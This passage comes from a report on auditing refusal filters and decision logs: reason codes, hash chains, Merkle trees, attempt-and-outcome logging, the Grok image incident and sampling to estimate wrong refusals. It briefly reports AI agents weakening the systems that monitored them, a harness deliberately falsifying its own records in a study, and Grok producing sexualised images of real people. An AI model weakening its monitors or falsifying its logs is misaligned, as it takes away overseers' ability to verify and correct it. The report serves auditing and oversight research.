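| Added later | 21 September: applicant appealed. 30 September: appeal succeeded because the payslip shows an income of $4,200; corrected score 3.8%; loan made. Repayment result to follow |

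With the corrected income, debt payments fall to 27% of income and the score drops below the threshold, so neither rule would refuse the loan. The officer could not have caught the mistake from the extracted figures alone. Only the repayment result will show whether the applicant was a good case in the sense used here.

### Reasons that name what decided the case

A company may want to know whether its refusals for suspected fraud are wrong more often than its refusals for high debt. It can use reason codes to compare them only if each code gives the actual reason for the refusal.

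Many filters check their rules in order and stop at the first one a case breaks. Suppose a filter checks rule A before rule B and refuses 600 cases, and someone later works out which rules each case broke.

| Rules broken | Refusals | Good cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 250 | 110 |
| A and B | 150 | 10 |
| B only | 200 | 30 |

Dropping rule A would release 110 good cases and 140 bad ones, because rule B would still refuse the 150 cases that broke both rules. A first-match log would hide this overlap. It would attribute 400 refusals to rule A, 120 of them wrong, so a manager reading it might expect the change to release 120 good cases and 280 bad ones, twice the actual number of bad cases. If the filter checked B first, the log would attribute 350 refusals to B and 250 to A, although the filter would refuse exactly the same cases. To avoid these problems, the filter has to keep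 checking after the first match, which it can do after returning its decision if speed matters.

Catch-all codes can also make a category's error rate look too low, because difficult cases are filed elsewhere. Suppose staff code 300 refusals as "fraud", of which 60 are wrong, and code another 100 doubtful fraud refusals as "other", of which 50 are wrong. The log shows an error rate of 20% for fraud, but the true rate is 110 / 400, or 27.5%. Kamimura's draft makes the category of a refusal optional, and its sample list includes "OTHER". A free-text note beside the code would let a reviewer reclassify such cases.

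Reasons written after a decision may be accurate, but a reader can't easily tell whether they led to the decision or were devised later to justify it. Courts face this problem when they review government agencies. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 1943 case in which the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency's record discloses. Returning to the rule in 2020, the Court said that an agency may elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. A filter can meet a similar standard by recording its reason when it decides. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags records created more than 24 hours after the decision, though it would miss a false timestamp.

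When a refusal is based on a score, the main reason is harder to identify because no single factor decides the case. Lenders often pick it by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average for other people, and the choice of comparison group can change which factor they pick.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
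| Length of credit history | 12 | 22 | 24 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 38 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 20 | 22 |

This applicant's largest shortfall is in credit history (10 points) when compared with applicants who barely passed, but in income (18 points) when compared with all applicants. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on credit decisions, a lender may use either method. The lender could truthfully give either reason, but the number of refusals coded "income" depends on the method, so the record should state which one was used.

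If the company has kept the input and the model version, it can test a stated reason by correcting the named factor and running the filter again. If the decision doesn't change, that factor alone doesn't explain the refusal. Another rule may also have required the refusal, which is a further reason to record every rule that fired.

### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes bases the contents of a record on what someone reading about a single decision may want to do: explain it, see its limits, re-derive it or challenge it. Brandes arrives at ten questions by asking which of these uses would fail if the record left a question unanswered.

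Brandes also tried the questions on real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to provide a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and to send it to a public database. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms, nearly all from one day in November 2026. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. The last column shows how many statements fully answered each question.

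| Question | Uses that need it | Full answers out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, see limits | 0 |
| What material was the decision based on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 |
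| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | See limits | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | See limits, challenge | 1 |
| Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive | 0 |
| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | 0 |

In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text explained why the item broke a rule, although the database has a field for this. Under a stricter reading, which required a specific fact about the item, 24 failed. The one that passed said that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it did not use. Another had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. None of the statements said how to challenge the decision, but this is less serious than it looks, because the law puts that information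 in the notice sent to the user, and Brandes examined only the public entries.

The sample is too small to estimate how common these faults are across billions of statements, and no independent person repeated the grading. The sample does show that a required field can be full of text and still omit information an auditor needs.

Brandes separates four properties that people often confuse:

- Conformance means that a record passes checks a computer can run on it, such as whether it has all the required fields.
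- Adequacy means that its answers are specific enough for a reader to use.
- Fidelity means that what it states about the decision is true.
- Merits concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record, in Brandes's sense, has adequacy and fidelity. Such a record can document a wrong decision and help a reviewer find the mistake. The error rates in this report measure the merits of decisions, but they rely on records that have adequacy and fidelity.

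To show how little conformance guarantees, Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one deliberate defect in each copy. A basic check against the record's schema, the formal description of its fields, caught all 51 copies with a missing required section but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions between fields. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three additional checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so the counts do not predict how many faults the checks would find in real records.

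Two further records show the limits of any automatic check of this kind. In one, Brandes changed a split vote among an item's labellers to a unanimous one. The record passed every check, and only a separate log of the votes could have exposed the change. The other record was truthful, but the system had misapplied a rule. The rule covered changes made to a medical trial after patients had started to enrol, and this change was made earlier. That record also passed, but a reader could find the mistake by comparing the dates with the rule.

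The ten questions would not be enough to evaluate a filter, because they leave out a case's probability of being sampled, any link to earlier attempts and the later outcome. A reader can assess one refusal without those fields, but an analyst estimating an error rate across thousands of refusals may need all three.

### How record-keeping changes behaviour

People who know that others will inspect their records may work more carefully, or may adjust the records. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. One respondent said colleagues had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

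Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. In the most serious example, a respondent described people changing information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues list falsifying records as a possible form of resistance, but they did not count how often it happened. Brandes cites the survey as if several respondents had described falsification, which the published answers do not support. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages may not apply to lenders or benefit offices.

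The example still applies to reason codes. If an office marks staff down for using "other", a clerk can choose a specific code that doesn't fit, and the log will look better while becoming less accurate. The risk is smaller if software writes the score and the rules at the moment of decision. Brandes recommends comparing a decision-maker's records with records that someone else writes. Software can also search a whole set of records for repeated text. Brandes found such repetition in the example records supplied with the schema, where a dispute over a data label and a request to admit new software had identical instructions for a challenge.

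### Keeping the input or only a hash

The field most useful for re-judging a refusal is often the most sensitive. A loan application contains details of someone's finances, and a prompt to an AI model may contain medical details or abusive material. When Chappidi and colleagues asked about obstacles to recording information automatically, respondents most often named legal compliance, including privacy and consent.

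One response is to store a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from the input. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Kamimura's draft requires a hash of every prompt and forbids storing the prompt itself, partly to keep the log from becoming a collection of harmful content. Someone who kept a copy of a prompt can hash it to show that it matches the logged refusal. But a reviewer who has only the hash cannot read the prompt, and so cannot judge whether the refusal was right.

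A hash can help with an appeal, because the person appealing can supply the original text and the company can confirm that it matches. But people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the company can't calculate the false discovery rate from their cases alone. Hashes also can't link one person's attempts if the wording changes slightly.

Hashing an input does not always protect privacy. An attacker who can guess the possible inputs can hash each one and look for a match. A date of birth within the past century has only about 36,500 possible values, which a computer can try almost instantly. Kamimura recommends limiting access to the log, limiting the rate of queries and deleting entries after a set time. Mixing a secret random value into each input before hashing also blocks this attack, as long as the value stays secret.

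A company that wants to re-judge refusals has to keep at least some inputs, and it can reduce the risk in several ways.

| Method | Protection | Cost to evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the inputs | A thief who copies the files can't read them without the key | Little, but losing the key makes re-judging impossible |
| Keep a random sample | Most people's inputs never enter the archive | Wider error margins, and no way to review a case outside the sample |
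| Restrict access | Fewer employees can read private material | Outside auditors may depend on the company's own reviewers |
| Set a deletion date | Old inputs can't leak after deletion | Late appeals and outcomes arrive when nobody can reread the case |

A company can estimate its false discovery rate without keeping every refused input. If it kept a random 60 of its 600 refused inputs and found that 15 were good, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 15% to 38%. With a sample of 100 and the same share of good cases, the interval would be 17% to 35%. The company has to decide whether to keep each input when it refuses it, before it knows which refusals will cause trouble. Sampling loses the most information about rare categories, because a 10% sample of a reason code with 12 refusals would contain about one case.

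These methods work best together. A company could encrypt a random sample, give a small review team access, have the team judge the cases within a few months and then delete the inputs while keeping the judgements. Destroying the key would delete the inputs quickly, because it makes every copy unreadable. Nobody could check the reviewers' work after that, so a second reviewer would need to judge some of the cases first.

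For loans, the deletion date has to be later. If the lender lets some applicants through as an experiment, it needs to keep their original inputs until it knows whether they repaid.

### What the law requires

In the EU, the main logging duties for AI filters have not yet taken effect. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set different periods.

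The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without changing the text of the three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and toys, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

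Article 12 does not list the fields a record of a refused loan application would need. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, which compares people with a reference database. In DATUREX's copy of the Act, the minimum log includes the input data only for searches that led to a match. An auditor with that log could recheck the matches but not look for people the system had missed. Six months is also too short to learn whether most borrowers repaid.

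US credit law has stricter rules on refusals. As of 2025, Regulation B let lenders either send the required reasons with a refusal or tell applicants that they could ask for them. For 25 months after notifying a consumer applicant of a refusal, lenders also had to keep the application, the information they had used to evaluate it and the stated reasons. The deletion date in the example record follows that rule. California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep the inputs and outputs of their automated decision systems for at least four years, including those for rejected applicants.

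## How to show that a log is complete and unaltered

A company can keep its records for as long as the law requires and still give an auditor a misleading log. The filter from the earlier sections refused 600 cases, 150 of them wrongly. Suppose someone removes 100 of the wrong refusals before an audit. The auditor will find 50 mistakes among 500 refusals and report a false discovery rate of 10% instead of 25%. The result would be the same if the company had never recorded those 100 refusals.

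A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were recorded, and it is complete if it has an entry for every case the filter received. Cryptography can provide strong evidence of integrity with little overhead, but evidence of completeness has to come partly from outside the log.

### Hash chains

The hashes described in the previous section can protect a whole log as well as a single input. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, which links the entries into a chain. The log below has four decisions and uses invented four-character hashes. Real hashes are much longer.

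| Entry | Decision | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 8107 accepted | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | Application 8108 refused | 5c1e | a94d |
| 3 | Application 8109 accepted | a94d | 07b2 |
| 4 | Application 8110 refused | 07b2 | e3f8 |

If an employee changes entry 2 from "refused" to "accepted", its hash changes to 61d0. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, a94d, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 5c1e.

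An employee who controls the whole log can hide the change by recalculating every later hash. Entry 3 would then contain 61d0, which changes entry 3's hash and therefore entry 4. The new chain is different but has no mismatches. Cutting entries off the end is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 4, the other three still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, points out that nobody can tell a shortened chain from one that was always that short.

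An outside checkpoint exposes both tricks. After entry 4, the company sends its auditor the message "four entries, last hash e3f8". The rewritten chain ends in a different hash, and the shortened chain has only three entries. A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the company sent it, so with hourly checkpoints an employee could still rewrite up to an hour of decisions unnoticed.

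Operators can chain log entries and still delete private data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an access-control system for AI agents that stores sensitive content separately and puts only its hash in the chain. The operator can later erase the content without breaking the chain, and the system records the erasure as a new entry. The log still shows that the decision took place, but nobody can re-judge it.

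### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against a checkpoint at the end of a chain means recalculating every entry after it. A Merkle tree needs far fewer steps. Write H for the hash calculation and h₁ to h₄ for the hashes of the four entries. The company combines them in pairs:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The company then publishes the root as its checkpoint. Suppose the applicant in entry 2 wants to confirm that the refusal is in the log. The company supplies entry 2, h₁ and h₃₄. The applicant hashes the entry to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₄, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the entry is in the log unaltered, and the applicant has confirmed this without reading anyone else's entry. For the same check, the company supplies 14 hashes if the log has 10,000 decisions and 20 if it has a million. A similar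 calculation can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

These techniques are decades old. Haber and Stornetta linked hashes in 1991 to show when a document existed. In the late 1990s, Bellare and Yee, and separately Schneier and Kelsey, worked on protecting logs on a computer that an attacker might later take over. Schneier and Kelsey's method exposes changes to entries written before the break-in, but the attacker can still add false entries afterwards. Crosby and Wallach published an efficient tree-based log in 2009. Certificate Transparency then used the idea across the internet to publicly log the certificates that identify websites.

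A dishonest company could still give the applicant one root and the auditor a different one, from a tree that omits the refusal. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, reports that the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this risk but left the details of a defence for later. Syta and colleagues supplied a defence in which a group of independent witnesses signs each checkpoint before anyone relies on it.

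In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a chain, a tree and checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Their system added about 48 millionths of a second per event, and publishing the checkpoints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry. They think a blockchain is worth using only when the parties have not agreed on someone neutral to hold the checkpoints. They say completeness is not a goal, because the system protects the events it receives but cannot show that it received them all.

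### An entry for every attempt

Kamimura's internet draft on AI refusals makes some missing entries visible by recording each request before the system decides what to do with it. The version from October 2026 works as follows:

1. A request arrives. Before any safety check begins, the AI system writes an ATTEMPT entry with an identifier, the time and a hash of the prompt.
2. The system writes exactly one outcome for that attempt: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. The outcome contains the attempt's identifier.
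3. The system signs both entries and registers them with a transparency service, which keeps an append-only log and returns a receipt for each one. SCITT, in the draft's title, is a general design for such services.
4. An auditor checks the signatures and receipts, matches each outcome to its attempt, and compares the totals.

The totals should satisfy

attempts = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

For the example filter, assuming no errors, that is 10,000 = 600 + 9,400 + 0. The table shows what would happen if the company tampered with its records in various ways.

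| Tampering | Attempts | Outcomes | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 100 DENY entries | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 attempts with no outcome |
| Invent 100 DENY entries | 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 outcomes with no attempt |
| Delete 50 outcomes and add a second outcome to 50 other attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 | The totals agree, but matching identifiers exposes the change |
| Delete 100 attempts together with their outcomes | 9,900 | 9,900 | Nothing, unless the service's log or a checkpoint shows the original entries |
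| Never log 100 requests | 9,900 | 9,900 | Nothing |
| Invent 100 requests and log them as refused | 10,100 | 10,100 | Nothing |
| Log 100 requests as refused but answer them | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nothing |

The system should log each attempt before deciding on it, because a system that logged only after deciding could skip awkward cases without leaving a gap. Kamimura's previous version stated that this order "prevents" selective logging, but the October version claims only that it makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts. An attempt may also lack an outcome because a person is still reviewing the case, so the draft recommends that companies document how long outcomes normally take.

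Kamimura acknowledges that the draft cannot detect a request that never received an ATTEMPT entry. Numbering requests at a point they all have to pass would help. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of AI agents, places independent witnesses at such points, including every call to a model, and has them number the events they observe. If the record contains requests 4,001 and 4,003 but not 4,002, an entry is missing. Numbering cannot reveal a request that takes a route without a witness, because that request never gets a number.

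The draft is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation. Kamimura's organisation has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

### The Grok images of January 2026

Kamimura cites the Grok incident as the reason for the draft. According to Kamimura, Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders could not check whether any refusals had occurred.

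Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked the account to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images, including those of men and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall.

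These reports support Kamimura's claim about scale, but the evidence about what the provider said is more mixed. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* quotes posts from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and said xAI had safeguards but was still improving them. A chatbot wrote those posts, so they are weak evidence of the company's position. The closest match is in X's annual risk reports to the EU. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that one described the controls on child sexual abuse material as "managed" and that none of the three assessed Grok.

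Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine of its journalists tested Grok after X announced restrictions. They submitted photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, warning that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In the other 24 cases, only seven replies described the request as inappropriate. The rest included generic error messages, pictures of different people and no response at all. Without refusal records, the reporters could not always tell a refusal from a fault. Accurate DENY and ERROR entries would have separated the two, if xAI had kept them.

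Outsiders could have checked part of such a log, because much of the activity was public. In early January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 user requests. An auditor could have checked whether the log had a GENERATE entry for each public image and an ATTEMPT entry for each public request. A missing entry would show that the log was incomplete. This check would not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could generate images in private.

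Regulators can also create records that the company does not control. The British regulator Ofcom planned to test Grok in February and March 2026 using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no provisional finding.

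### Signed records of test attacks

Sabey (2026), in *Refusal Transparency*, proposes a way to show that a system refuses particular attacks. An operator runs a published set of attacks, such as an attempt to amend the rules illegally, against a fresh, isolated copy of the software that governs its AI agents. The operator then signs a file containing the exact refusal message for each attack, the events that a successful attack would have recorded, and the full log of the attempt. A reader can verify the signature and confirm that none of those events took place.

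The July 2026 version of this draft gives each run a new number, called a seed, to stop an operator from reusing an old log. The seed determines the identifiers in the test and the order of some steps, so a log from an earlier run will not match the new one.

Kamimura's log covers live requests, and someone still has to work out which of them the system should have refused. Sabey's tests contain only attacks that should fail, so a reader can calculate recall directly. If the system refused 19 of 20 attacks, its recall on that set would be 95%. Real attackers may try attacks outside the set, and the false positive rate remains unknown because the set contains no legitimate requests. The operator also runs the tests itself, and nothing in the file proves that the tested copy of the system matches the one in use.

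### Why a log needs a second writer

Any log that only the audited company writes has the same weakness. Zhao proves that such a log cannot establish its own completeness. The argument starts from what Zhao calls an auditable claim, one for which the operator has specified everything on the list in the previous section. If the claim is that every action followed the policy, there are three possible verdicts:

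- It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- It is supported if there is evidence that the records cover every action, and each action followed the policy.
- It is undecidable in all other cases, and the auditor should name the missing record.

Two companies can have identical logs even though one refused every prohibited request and the other refused all but one, which it answered and left out of the log. An auditor who reads only the logs has to give both companies the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second company and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints do not help, because the omitted request was never in the log.

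In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's log passes every integrity check and lists three external emails, while the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The log may be incomplete, but the gateway's record doesn't identify who sent the fourth email, and a person could have used the account.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much a second record helps. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record. A harness is the program that runs an AI agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and records what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its record in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The chain passed verification every time. A ledger kept outside the harness detected the falsification in all 28 runs.

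The ledger also revealed refusals that were unintentionally missing from the records. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply from the model. If a reply contains several, the harness rejects it and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops some replies with invalid arguments. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls for these reasons, and nothing in the records indicated a gap.

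Comparing records with the ledger detected alterations more reliably than careful reading did. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and mixed the altered records with the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. In a later test on new records, an automatic comparison with the ledger found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

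The second record can be wrong too. When a harness reported a failed test as a success, both in its own record and to the model, the ledger of messages contained the same false result. The researchers caught the error only because the ledger also recorded whether each program had exited with an error. A company could also rewrite a ledger it controls. To check for this, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger.

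An agent should not be able to change the log of its own actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites US government security controls that call for dividing sensitive duties and protecting audit records from unauthorised changes. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them.

### Checking a claim about every request

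If a company states that its image filter "refuses every request to undress a real person", nobody can check the claim until the company adds the details that Zhao's definition requires.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Image policy 6, which defines these requests |
| Actions and period | All requests to the image service in March, through the app, the website and other software |
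| Records and writers | The filter's decision log; a separate log of requests and responses from a hosting company that carries all the traffic |
| Decision rule | Zhao's three verdicts |

The filter's log lists 10,000 requests and labels 400 of them as requests to undress a real person. It shows that the filter refused all 400, refused another 200 requests for other reasons, and accepted the remaining 9,400. But the hosting company's log lists 10,040 requests, 40 more than the filter's log.

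If one of the 40 extra requests asked for a real person to be undressed and the service returned the image, that one example disproves the claim, provided it is authentic, even if many other records are missing. If the hosting company kept only hashes, nobody can tell what the 40 requests asked for or whether the claim is true. If all 40 were harmless, the filter's log was incomplete, but the claim could still be true.

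The auditor would then have to check the 9,400 accepted requests, because the filter may have failed to recognise some that it should have refused. In Zhao's example, an auditor can check the policy by comparing recipients and file hashes, but here someone has to interpret each request. If reviewers read a random 1,000 and found no violations, the rest could still contain some. With 26 violations among the 9,400, a sample of that size would miss them all about one time in 20. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the company could reasonably claim to have refused at least 93% of the requests it should have refused, but it could not claim to have refused every one without checking all 9,400.

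## Re-judging a random sample of refused cases

Re-judging a random sample of refused cases is also the most direct way to measure a filter's false discovery rate, the share of its refusals that were wrong. It works only when a second review can determine whether a refusal was correct, as it can for a removed post but not for a refused loan.

### Drawing and weighting the sample

The company first decides which refusals the estimate will cover. Agarwal and colleagues recommend taking one policy area, market, language, model version and period at a time, because comparing figures from different groups can make errors appear where there are none. The company should also merge repeated attempts and leave out entries that aren't decisions, such as timeouts and withdrawn applications.

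Next, the company groups the refusals by score band and reason code and draws some at random from each group, or stratum. This guarantees that the sample includes cases with rare reason codes.

Reviewers should judge each case without seeing the filter's score, stated reason or decision. A reviewer who receives only refusals knows what the filter decided, so the company has to mix in some accepted cases. After recording a verdict, reviewers can read the stated reason and check whether it was accurate.

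In an earlier example, 200 of the filter's 600 refusals scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and the other 400 scored higher. Suppose the company re-judges 60 from the lower band and 40 from the higher one.

| Score | Refusals | Re-judged | Good cases found | Weight of each case | Estimated good cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 60 | 33 | 200 / 60 = 3.3 | 110 |
| Above 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 4 | 400 / 40 = 10 | 40 |
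| **Total** | **600** | **100** | **37** | | **150** |

Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, as before, gives a false discovery rate of 150 / 600, or 25%, instead of the unweighted 37%.

To find the margin of error, the company calculates the following for each band and adds the results:

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

Here N is the number of refusals in the band, n is the number re-judged and p is the share of those that were good. The two bands contribute 117 and 332, and the square root of their sum is about 21. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, so the number of wrong refusals is 150 plus or minus 42, and the false discovery rate is between 18% and 32%.

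About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the higher band, where each re-judged case represents ten refusals. Moving 15 reviews from the borderline band to the higher one would reduce the margin from 42 to 39. Reviewers may prefer borderline cases because they find more mistakes among them, but a large band with few mistakes can matter more to the total.

Adding the 9,350 good cases that the filter accepted gives a false positive rate of 1.6%, with a range of 1.1% to 2.0%. If the company had assumed that all 9,400 accepted cases were good instead of checking them, it would still have gotten 1.6%. This shortcut works only when few accepted cases are bad.

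### When wrong refusals are rare

The interval formula above becomes unreliable when nearly every refusal is right. If reviewers find no mistakes in the sample, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though there may be mistakes among the refusals they didn't review.

A better method is to calculate the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample, meaning one with no wrong refusals. If a share p of refusals are wrong, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of 100 therefore rules out error rates above about 3%, and one of 300 rules out rates above about 1%.

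Estimating a rare error rate takes far more cases than ruling out a high one.

| Error rate | Clean cases needed to rule it out | Cases needed to estimate it to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | about 860 |
| 1% | 300 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | about 96,000 |

Even with the smaller samples, a company with a good filter may find mistakes. If 0.5% of its refusals are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain no mistakes only about 22% of the time. One mistake raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 470 cases to show that the rate was below 1%.

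Reviewers' mistakes can be a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose a company re-judges 10,000 refusals, 100 of which were wrong, and its reviewers misjudge 2% of cases. They will recognise 98 of the 100 wrong refusals, but they will also call 198 of the 9,900 correct ones wrong. The company will report an error rate of 3.0%, about three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the refusals it counts as wrong will have been correct.

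The company can correct for this if it knows how often reviewers err:

true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of correct refusals that reviewers call wrong, and b is the share of wrong refusals that they call correct. If both are 2%, correcting an observed rate of 2.96% for these errors gives the true rate of 1%. But if the company thought that a was 2.5%, it would calculate a rate of 0.5%, so a small error in measuring the reviewers' accuracy would halve the estimate. Re-judging more refusals wouldn't fix this. When a quarter of refusals are wrong, the same reviewers would report 26%, which is close enough for most purposes.

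### Denied unemployment claims

The state investigations of denied unemployment claims mentioned earlier make up the US Labor Department's Denied Claims Accuracy programme. The department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes separate samples for three kinds of denial: monetary (whether someone earned enough to qualify), separation (why they left their job) and nonseparation (continuing requirements, such as looking for work). Each state investigates at least 150 denials of each kind a year.

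That is about three a week, whether the state issued 300 such denials that week or 3,000. The Department therefore gives busy weeks more weight:

improper denial rate = sum over weeks of (N_h / N) × (x_h / m_h)

N_h is the number of denials in week h, and N is the total for the year. Investigators completed m_h cases from that week and found x_h of them improper. The results below cover July 2022 to June 2023.

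| Type of denial | Denials | Cases investigated | Improper denials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.26% | ±0.78 points |
| Separation | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.05% | ±0.65 points |
| Nonseparation | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.94% | ±0.69 points |

Together these rates imply about 743,000 improper denials out of 6.1 million, or 12%. The Department also publishes adjusted rates, which leave out mistakes that the state corrected or an appeal reversed before the investigation ended. The adjusted rates imply that about 624,000 improper denials remained, so corrections and appeals had fixed only about one in six.

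Investigators examine only the kind of issue that led to the denial. If a state wrongly decided that a worker was unavailable for work, they count the denial as improper without checking whether the worker had earned enough to qualify. Some of these workers may have been ineligible for another reason.

California's error rate depends even more on what counts as a mistake. According to NELP, 97% of the state's monetary denials in the 2023 results contained an error, but only 26% were improper. In most of the others, the state had mishandled a required check of the worker's more recent wages, but the worker did not qualify anyway.

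Sorting the results by how the agency handled the claim can help show where errors occur. Nationally, 7% of monetary denials followed a recalculation that did not consider wages from outside the usual period. Investigators found that 56% of these were improper, so this group accounted for more than a third of all improper monetary denials. NELP suggests that agencies may recalculate mainly when wage records are unclear. In California, 90% of the denials in this group were improper, but that figure came from only 27 cases, each representing about 1,100 denials.

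Investigators often had to work without the claimant's account. They completed about 97% of the sampled cases but did not interview the claimant in 57% of monetary, 49% of separation and 43% of nonseparation cases. The Department considers information from agency records, employers and other parties sufficient for an informed decision. But if an employer reports misconduct and the investigator never hears from the worker, the second decision may repeat a mistake in the first.

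A less thorough investigation can also miss errors. In a 1991 pilot on paid claims, the Department compared telephone investigations with in-person ones in four states. In three of them, investigators found only 60% as much overpayment by telephone as in person. By 2022–23, investigators met the claimant in person in fewer than 1% of denial cases.

To check that the programme's records are complete, the Department of Labor compares the number of denials available for sampling with counts from the states' other reports, according to its *ETA Advisory File*. If the difference is too large, the Department attaches a warning to the state's results. It also notes any weeks in which the state drew no sample.

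These rates cover both human and automated decisions. Software can easily compare recorded wages with a threshold, but deciding whether someone had a good reason to quit is harder to automate. The 2024 files on the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page divide improper denials by type, cause and responsible party, but not by whether a person or software made the decision.

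### Medicare Advantage denials

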